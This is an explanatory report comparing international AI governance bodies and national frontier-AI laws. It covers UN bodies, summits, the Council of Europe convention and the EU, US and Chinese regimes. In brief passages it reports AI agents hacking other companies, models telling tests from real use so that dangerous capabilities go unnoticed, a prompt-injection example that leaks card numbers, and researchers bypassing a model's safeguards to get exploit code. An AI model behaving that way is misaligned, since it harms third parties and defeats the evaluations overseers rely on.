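# International cooperation on AI safety, security and reliability, and the gaps in national and multilateral approaches

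## How international cooperation on AI risks is organised

Governments work together, often with companies and scientists, to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence. This cooperation has no central authority. Governments meet in United Nations bodies and at a series of summits, negotiate treaties and declarations, connect their testing institutes and hold bilateral talks. Most rules that courts can enforce are still national. The work focuses on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and especially on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

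Few countries build such models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for 15%. Nearly every other government therefore has to deal with systems that foreign companies designed under foreign law and that its own officials may never have examined.

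### Safety, security and reliability

AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system's own behaviour or from its misuse, including the loss of human control. If a user asks an assistant to clear out old email and it also deletes the family's tax records, that is a small safety failure.

AI security means protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and protecting people from attacks that use AI. For instance, someone might hide an instruction in a web page so that an AI shopping assistant reading the page sends the user's card number to a stranger.

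Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job across users, languages and conditions. A pharmacy chatbot that gives the right dose in English but the wrong one in Amharic is unreliable.

Official usage is looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines security as a system's resilience to technical interference, which does not cover protecting people from attackers who use AI. Its definition of reliability covers only the conditions for which a system was designed, so the pharmacy chatbot would count as reliable if it was designed only for English speakers. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) treats both reliability and security as parts of safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Sengupta reads the change as a turn towards narrower security priorities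 and away from broader effects on society. Two governments that promise to cooperate on "AI safety" may therefore mean different work.

All three problems cross borders. Suppose a company trains a model in one country and runs it on servers in a second, and scammers in a third use it to write convincing messages from a fake bank. Police in the third country can talk to the victims, authorities in the second can reach the servers and usage logs, and the regulator best placed to make the company change the model is in the first.

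A model's security may depend on the data centre that holds it, because a thief who copies its trained parameters there can run it anywhere. Developers can also lawfully publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no government can recall the copies. Reliability failures are harder to notice. Testers in one country check a model in their own language, and the errors appear among speakers of another language in a country where perhaps nobody has the access or equipment to test it. Sengupta reports a similar concern that the shared benchmarks governments use in joint testing may not reflect the world's linguistic and cultural diversity.

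### Five forms of cooperation

Governments cooperate in five main ways, which differ in who must obey and in what happens to those who do not.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding treaty on AI. A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, while a signature alone mostly signals intent. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists only one, by the European Union.

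Soft law consists of principles, declarations and codes that states or companies accept without legal obligation. Governments can agree on it quickly, but a government that ignores it risks little beyond embarrassment. Voluntary commitments have the same weakness because they are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Ten members now compare methods through a technical network. The AI Security Institute (2026) describes the network as driving forward the science of evaluation, which uses structured tests to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The members have to agree on how to measure a model, which is easier than agreeing on what the law should require. They produce evidence, which a government or company still has to act on.

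Bilateral channels let two governments talk privately. The channel between the United States and China matters most because so much of the world's computing power is in those two countries. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (February 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues described US-China cooperation as "tentative and narrow", with the most concrete work aimed at avoiding unintended conflict from autonomous weapons. They also argued that wider consensus on military AI is impossible until the two countries agree.

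National law can have effects abroad, usually because foreign companies want access to a market. When the European Union ratified the Council of Europe convention in May 2026, it declared that it would meet its duties concerning private companies through its AI Act, which covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. A developer in California or Shenzhen that sells in Europe therefore has to comply with the Act, but the declaration does not protect that developer's customers in Nairobi.

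People disagree about whether this scattered arrangement is a defect. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of the AI company OpenAI have called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes. Kerry and colleagues think this is premature. They argue that a "network of networks" adapts faster, and that its duplication is useful because one forum can succeed where another fails. They compare it with the internet, which runs without a central governing body, though they concede that engineers had to add security and privacy later. The comparison is weakest for risks where a single gap is enough to cause harm. Spare routes help a message arrive, but restrictions on a dangerous open-weight model in nine countries achieve little if a tenth allows its release.

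### From the OECD principles to the first Global Dialogue

The early instruments were statements of values. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI, which the leaders of the G20 economies endorsed. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, issued a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 15 members, to bring research closer to policy, and merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. More than 50 international initiatives on AI governance were under way by October 2023, according to a count by the research group Global Partners Digital, cited by Sengupta.

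After ChatGPT appeared, attention shifted to the most advanced AI systems. In May 2023 the G7 group of advanced economies launched its Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of these systems. That November Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular synthesis of the science, and Britain opened the first state-funded AI safety institute shortly afterwards. The network of these institutes dates from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 gave more attention to economic benefit and inclusion.

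The United Nations set up its own institutions later. An advisory body proposed a global approach in September 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies with fairly modest resources. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The other body, the Global Dialogue, is a forum for governments and other interested parties to exchange experience. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents it as the first such forum to give every country a seat. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue's current mandate covers only the New York session.

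Rival groupings have also formed. The United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in December 2025. In July 2026 China signed the agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with countries including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN's role as host is now contested too. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

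### The main bodies and instruments

| Body or instrument | Members or participants | Legal force | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | OECD; G20 leaders endorsed them | Soft law | Guide national policy | Sengupta |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | 193 states adopted it | Soft law | Set ethical norms based on human rights | Sengupta |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | G7 | Soft law | Set a code of conduct and a reporting framework for developers | Sengupta |
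| AI summits (since 2023) | Varies; 92 countries and organisations signed at New Delhi | Soft law | Agree declarations and gather promises | Sengupta |
| International AI Safety Report (since 2025) | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | None | Summarise research on general-purpose AI | Bengio and colleagues |
| Institutes' network (2024) | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, UK, US | None | Improve and compare evaluations | AI Security Institute |
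| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 21 signatories, of which the EU has ratified | Binding on parties once in force | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty Database |
| UN scientific panel (2025) | 40 experts from all UN regions | None | Assess evidence, without policy recommendations | Tanner and colleagues |
| UN Global Dialogue (2025) | All 193 UN member states, with other stakeholders | None | Discuss governance and share practice | Tanner and colleagues |
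| Pax Silica (2025) | 24 signatories | Non-binding declaration | Secure technology supply chains | Tanner and colleagues |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 29 founding signatories | Intergovernmental agreement, signed July 2026 | Promote cooperation and global governance | Xinhua |

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its convention in June. Kerry and colleagues and Sengupta both report signatures from 46 member states and 36 others, but 46 is the number of member states that drafted the convention.

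### Six kinds of gap

A governance gap is a risk, actor or country that existing rules and institutions do not cover, or cover only formally. Qiao and colleagues made one of the broadest recent attempts to measure such gaps in a report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. They used public information up to 31 August 2026 to score 24 countries on 22 indicators, and counted how many countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for each indicator.

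The most visible gap is in participation, because some countries that build AI or are harmed by it are excluded from the forums where others make decisions. The institutes' network includes neither China nor India, and Kenya is its only African member. However, Kerry and colleagues expect forums with a broader range of countries to find narrower common ground, and the body with the widest membership in the table is only a forum for discussion.

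Gaps in the coverage of risks arise from how each institution sets its scope. The Council of Europe convention does not apply to national defence. Qiao and colleagues also leave military AI out of their assessment, though they acknowledge its importance. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. Each of these choices is defensible, but a risk can still be left out by all of them.

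Some gaps are gaps in knowledge, which neither wider membership nor a stricter treaty would close. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Testing does not easily resolve this, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

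Only about a quarter of the countries that Qiao and colleagues scored had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for cross-border notification and joint exercises. Sharing information is difficult partly because legal definitions of an AI incident differ. The term broadly means an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, but one country may require a report where its neighbour does not. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

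Verification lets one party to an agreement check that another is keeping it, and enforcement follows if the check fails. Qiao and colleagues point out that companies know most about their own models, and that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's statements whether it has put its safeguards in place. More than 40% of the countries in their study had stable arrangements for independent verification, but the share was below 30% for mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and enforcement across borders.

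International processes also move slowly compared with AI development. Work on the Council of Europe convention began in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. In July 2026, the UN panel estimated that capacity on software work was doubling every four to seven months for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. At that rate, their capacity would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the first and second Global Dialogues.

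### Why different assessments find different gaps

Qiao and colleagues base their scores on 130 smaller items, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute or a law specific to AI. Public documents can settle such questions, but they are much less likely to show whether the institute gets access to a model before release or whether anyone enforces the law. The sample includes only three lower-middle- or low-income countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), so it provides little evidence about poorer states in general, and Qiao and colleagues themselves warn against treating the results as a ranking. The contributors included staff from Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, alongside European academics and safety researchers, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

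Other methods have different limitations. Comparing laws reveals missing statutes but can overlook those that go unused. Counting members shows who is absent, but not which members stay silent. Joint tests by several governments can reveal that two teams measure the same model differently, which reading treaties would not, but they cover only the models and tasks the teams select. Audits of voluntary commitments depend on what companies publish. Incident databases record harm that has already happened, and mostly harm reported in the press. The OECD's monitor draws on media reports, and Qiao and colleagues caution that growth in its records is not the same as growth in actual incidents. The diplomatic record preserves what governments said in public, and theory can explain why a state might break a promise without showing that it has.

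Findings also depend on who is asked. The UN's consultations before the Geneva session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. The method used can also change how a single country appears. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it, so it would appear in a count of signatories but not in a comparison of legal duties.

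## National rules compared: what they require and where their reach ends

A country's AI law can bind a company only if the company has some connection with that country. The European Union relies on access to its market, China on services offered to the public inside China, and South Korea on effects on Korean users. American export controls instead restrict what leaves the country. A use of AI with none of these connections falls outside all of these laws, even if it is dangerous.

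The table gives the main rules on advanced models as of early December 2026, except for the United Kingdom entry, which is as of the end of 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Who has duties | Before release | After release | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; risk assessment for the most advanced models | Continuing risk reduction, incident reports | AI Office of the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
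| United States (federal) | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Up to 30 days of government access | None in the executive order | National Security Agency and others | None in the order |
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Published safety framework and a report on each new model | Keeping to the framework, incident reports | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
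| China | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion | Labels, removal of illegal content | Cyberspace Administration | Fines under other laws, suspension |
| South Korea | AI businesses that affect the Korean market or Korean users | Risk assessment for the largest models | Labels, risk monitoring | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |
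| Japan | AI businesses in general | None | Cooperation with government inquiries | Central government | None |
| United Kingdom | Whoever existing laws cover | None specific to AI models | Duties under existing laws | Existing regulators | Varies by law |

The penalties differ enormously. A model provider with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion in the EU, based on the ceiling given in the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The same company would risk $1 million per violation in California. In South Korea it would risk about $20,000, and the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year after the law took effect in January 2026.

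### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

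Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks.

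A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet its legal duties and show by other means that it does. The European Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed, but Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

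The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. The office can demand documents, examine a model, order changes and impose fines. It can fine a provider just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

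The office used the powers quickly. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties depend on a model being placed on the EU market, so it is unclear whether they apply to what a model does during a company's own tests elsewhere.

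The Act has other, clearer limits. It exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts systems that a European company sells only outside the Union, provided nobody uses their output in the Union.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. They also softened the duty on companies to make sure that staff understand AI, so companies now only have to take measures to support such learning.

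The same regulation added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The legislators wrote that the changes as a whole do not lower protection. That is true of the rules for general-purpose models, which are not delayed, but it is harder to accept for someone whose job application is rejected by a high-risk system in early 2027, before the delayed rules apply.

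### The United States

No federal statute places a general safety duty on developers of frontier models. The closest federal rule is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026. It directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide, through a classified process, how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be to make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order sets no interval before public release, although summaries often describe the 30 days that way. It also expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

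The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. Tanner and colleagues also point out that the order gives only a consultative role to the federal standards institute, whose AI centre already has testing agreements with the main developers.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued a compulsory export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two versions of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected cybersecurity defenders. The directive made no exception for Anthropic's foreign staff or for citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable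 new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

The directive gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same exploit task to at least eight other models and that all of them succeeded, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those results are right, the directive made an American product unavailable worldwide while foreign users could get the same help elsewhere. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic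 trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and access returned on 1 July.

OpenAI reached a similar result in a different way. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad launch about two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that after Anthropic's experience no developer could treat such a request as optional. The government finished its voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that remain unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework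 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but they object that no statute with open procedures governs this power. The think tank also wants court review. The government's case is that a serious flaw may need action within hours, and the think tank concedes that the June directive may have been legitimate.

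State laws fill part of the gap. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, counted more than 70 AI-related laws passed in at least 27 states that year. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important for frontier models. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, broadly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, but they don't need approval to release it. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes otherwise voluntary promises enforceable, although the company still chooses what to promise.

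New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations.

These laws may not last. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and by June 2026 the Department of Justice had joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed writing the California and New York laws and an Illinois bill into federal law, then barring states from adding their own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept such a ban only in narrow areas and only if the federal rules were strong. The outcome also matters abroad, because California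 requires developers to publish safety documents that a regulator in any country can read, whereas the federal framework is secret.

### China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI do not cover research, a company's internal use or services aimed only at overseas customers, according to the Takshashila Institution. Before launching a public chatbot that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The assessment deals largely with content that Chinese law prohibits. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material. Risks such as loss of control appear mostly in a non-binding safety framework backed by the government. China can block foreign services that break its rules, but the measures do not protect foreigners who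 use Chinese services built for export.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. Developers of the largest systems, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the ministry. The Act's scope is therefore closer to the EU Act's than its low fines suggest.

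Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but the Act itself contains no fines. A company that ignored the guidance would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government, which may matter more in Japan than a small fine.

The United Kingdom has left AI regulation to existing bodies, such as the regulators for data protection and medicines. The government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced government testers, but it examines models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to stop a release.

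### One model under several laws

Suppose a large company in San Francisco trains a frontier model, sells it in Europe and offers it online elsewhere. One customer is a maternity clinic in a country with no AI law. Its nurses use the model to summarise patients' notes. Suppose instead that the company publishes the model's parameters and the clinic runs its own copy.

| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model |
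|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | California: safety framework that also covers internal use. EU: notice to the Commission if the company plans to sell there | The same |
| US federal review | Voluntary | Reportedly outside the framework |
| Release in the United States | California: published report. No approval needed | The same |
| Release in the EU | All duties for the most advanced models | The same; smaller open-source models have lighter documentation duties |
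| A European firm builds a hiring tool on it | High-risk duties from December 2027 | The same |
| The clinic uses it | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty |
| A user removes the safeguards | The company can close the account, but the clinic's country cannot require it to | Nobody can withdraw the copy |
| The US government orders a withdrawal | The clinic may lose access overnight | Existing copies keep working |

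The clinic gets some indirect protection. Developers often sell one model everywhere, so a safeguard they add for the EU may also work in the clinic. But they can adapt products to each market. Meta and Apple have withheld some models or features from Europe, citing uncertainty about the rules, according to the Takshashila Institution. Developers could also offer a weaker safeguard where no law requires a strong one. And if the model keeps leaving a drug allergy out of notes written in the local language, the European risk assessment would probably miss it, because the assessment is designed to find large-scale harm and this is an ordinary reliability failure. The clinic's government may have laws on medical negligence or data protection, but it has no right to the documents that European regulators can demand.

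Releasing a model's weights openly changes the later steps most. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the White House told companies its framework would not cover open-source models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these models' risks, but only at the right chokepoints. For this model, the last dependable chance to act is before publication, when only the California and EU duties apply. Even fewer duties would apply if a Chinese company published the model and never offered a service in Europe or to the Chinese public.

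### For and against different national rules

One argument for national variety is that nobody yet knows which rules work. Japan relies on guidance and the EU on fines, and a single world rule in 2023 would have prevented any comparison of the two. The EU used early experience with the AI Act when it amended the law. OpenAI's proposal to turn state laws into a federal one also depends on states having written them first. But countries can learn from each other's rules only if they can see the results, and the secrecy of the American framework removes much of that benefit.

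Another argument is democratic choice. The EU had to weigh its ban on sexual deepfakes against freedom of expression under its own charter, and other countries may reasonably draw the line elsewhere. Constitutions also differ. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the US government little room to regulate open-weight models. A strict international rule on such models might therefore fail in the US, which has the most computing power.

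But national rules leave some uses uncovered, such as the clinic's, and may impose conflicting duties. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, while the June directive barred all foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not have obeyed both, and avoided the conflict in 2026 only because the directive ended a month before the EU's enforcement powers began. The directive's wording also covered British staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

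The June episode also showed how little warning allies get. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, took effect at once and kept the models offline for 19 days. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, presents the episode as part of a wider shift in which decisions about who may use frontier models are moving out of open politics. A hospital or bank abroad that depends on such a model has no say in these decisions and no court in which to challenge them.

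Differences between national rules are easiest to defend when a rule's effects stay mostly within the country, as with chatbot labels or standards for hiring tools. They are much harder to defend for access to models that other countries depend on, and for open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse. In those cases governments should at least give each other advance notice, which none of the laws compared here requires.

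### Compliance

These legal texts do not show who complies with them. The Takshashila Institution scored the United States, the EU, China and India from 0 to 10 on five criteria, including transparency and the state's capacity to govern, and acknowledged that the scoring was partly subjective. It called the EU's transparency and accountability measures the most comprehensive, but found that only three member states had designated both of the national authorities that the Act requires.

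The EU AI Office's planned staff and budget are also inadequate, according to a report by the think tank Pour Demain cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small office supervising several of the world's richest companies may have to accept much of what they tell it.

The EU may be less strict in practice than its legal text suggests, and the United States stricter. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, yet within four weeks one developer had withdrawn two models and another had restricted a launch. Tech Policy Press describes a process with no published criteria or timelines, in which companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

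Company employees are often the first to know whether a model meets legal requirements. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for them to report violations. It keeps these reports confidential, so the public will usually learn of a breach only if the office acts on it.

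## Treaties, principles and who takes part in them

There are many international instruments on AI. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 in November 2025. Most involve few countries, and the best-known attempt to measure who takes part dates from 2024.

### The count of 118

The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts formed in October 2023 to advise the UN Secretary-General. Its members chose seven initiatives from outside the UN, each with governments from several regions:

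- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Of the UN's 193 member states, seven had joined or endorsed all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 24 had joined or endorsed between three and six, 44 one or two, and 118 none. Participation by the EU or the African Union did not count as participation by their member states. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 states in the UN's Western group had joined or endorsed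 at least one initiative.

These results depend partly on the choice of sample. Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no other country could have scored seven. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which cover nearly every country. It also left out regional agreements, such as the Windhoek Statement on AI in Southern Africa (2022), which appears in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A state that helped write the Windhoek Statement could therefore score zero.

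The Advisory Body explained these limits, but later publications that cite the figure often omit them. Camelli and de Mooij wrote in January 2026 that 118 countries "remain excluded" from existing international initiatives. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) repeats the number from the UN's trade and development agency and describes these countries as not engaged in major AI governance discussions. Both use the present tense, although the data end with the Seoul summit of May 2024.

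The figure of 118 non-participating countries is almost certainly too high now. By 21 February 2026, 91 countries and international organisations had signed the New Delhi summit declaration, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Southeast Asian Countries Advance International AI Collaboration and Adoption* (2026). Only 75 countries had belonged to anything in the 2024 sample, so some of the signatories must come from the other 118 unless at least 16 are organisations. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva Dialogue in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

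The answer depends heavily on what counts as taking part:

| Test of taking part | Countries that pass |
|---|---|
| Adopted UNESCO's recommendation (2021) | 193 |
| Sent a delegation to the Geneva Dialogue (2026) | 163 |
| Signed the New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Up to 91, including some organisations |
| Belonged to at least one of the seven sampled initiatives (2024) | 75 |
| Signed the Council of Europe convention (2026) | 20, plus the EU |
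| Belonged to all seven sampled initiatives (2024) | 7 |
| Has duties under the Council of Europe convention in force | 0 |

### Three gaps and seven recommendations

The Advisory Body used its count as evidence of a representation gap. It argued that countries outside these groups cannot shape the agenda, and that the agenda therefore neglects some of their priorities, such as access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict.

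It also found a coordination gap. It listed 27 instruments in the UN system that may apply to AI, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and 23 of them are binding. Another 29 UN documents deal specifically with AI, but none is binding. Outside the UN, the main technical standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by mid-2024 without agreeing on what words such as "safety" and "fairness" mean, so meeting one body's safety standard may not show that a product meets another's.

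The third problem was an implementation gap, in which governments made commitments without the money or follow-up to carry them out. The Advisory Body made seven recommendations in response to these gaps, with different outcomes.

| Recommendation | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Created in August 2025, with 40 members | Tanner and colleagues |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Created in August 2025 as a yearly forum that does not negotiate | Camelli and de Mooij |
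| AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office for digital and emerging technologies opened in January 2025, with a wider remit than AI | Camelli and de Mooij |
| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal in July 2026 | United Nations |
| Standards exchange, capacity development network, global data framework | Absent from a January 2026 description of the UN's AI institutions | Camelli and de Mooij |

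Governments have so far accepted the proposals that produce reports and meetings. The fund would require governments to pay, and the standards exchange would require independent bodies to open their work to one another. Even the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget and relies on voluntary contributions.

### The Council of Europe convention

One initiative in the Advisory Body's sample has become a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The Council's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries negotiated the text, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. A framework convention sets general duties and lets each state decide how to meet them.

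Under Article 3, the convention covers activities throughout an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has no separate category for large-scale accidents or cyberattacks, so it covers them only through their effects on these three.

The convention's duties are strongest for public authorities and for companies acting on their behalf. If a city hires a firm to run an algorithm that decides who gets housing benefit, the convention applies in full. A state need only "address" the risks from all other private activity, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen when it signs or ratifies. The Treaty Database records three such declarations. Norway and the EU will apply the convention's principles to private companies, the EU through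 its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The United States has made no declaration. Even if it ratified, it could cite existing consumer protection law as its "other measures" and leave its AI developers with no new duties.

The convention has two exemptions for security work. It does not cover national defence at all, including an army's targeting software. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses a frontier model to search private messages could rely on this second exemption.

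Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion matters for frontier models because developers make some of the most serious safety decisions before release.

Within that scope, the duties are broad but loosely worded. Under Article 12, states should promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. Articles 14 and 15 cover remedies, including a way to complain when an AI system has seriously affected a person's rights. Article 16 requires states to identify, assess and reduce risks, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. States must report their progress to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines or inspect companies.

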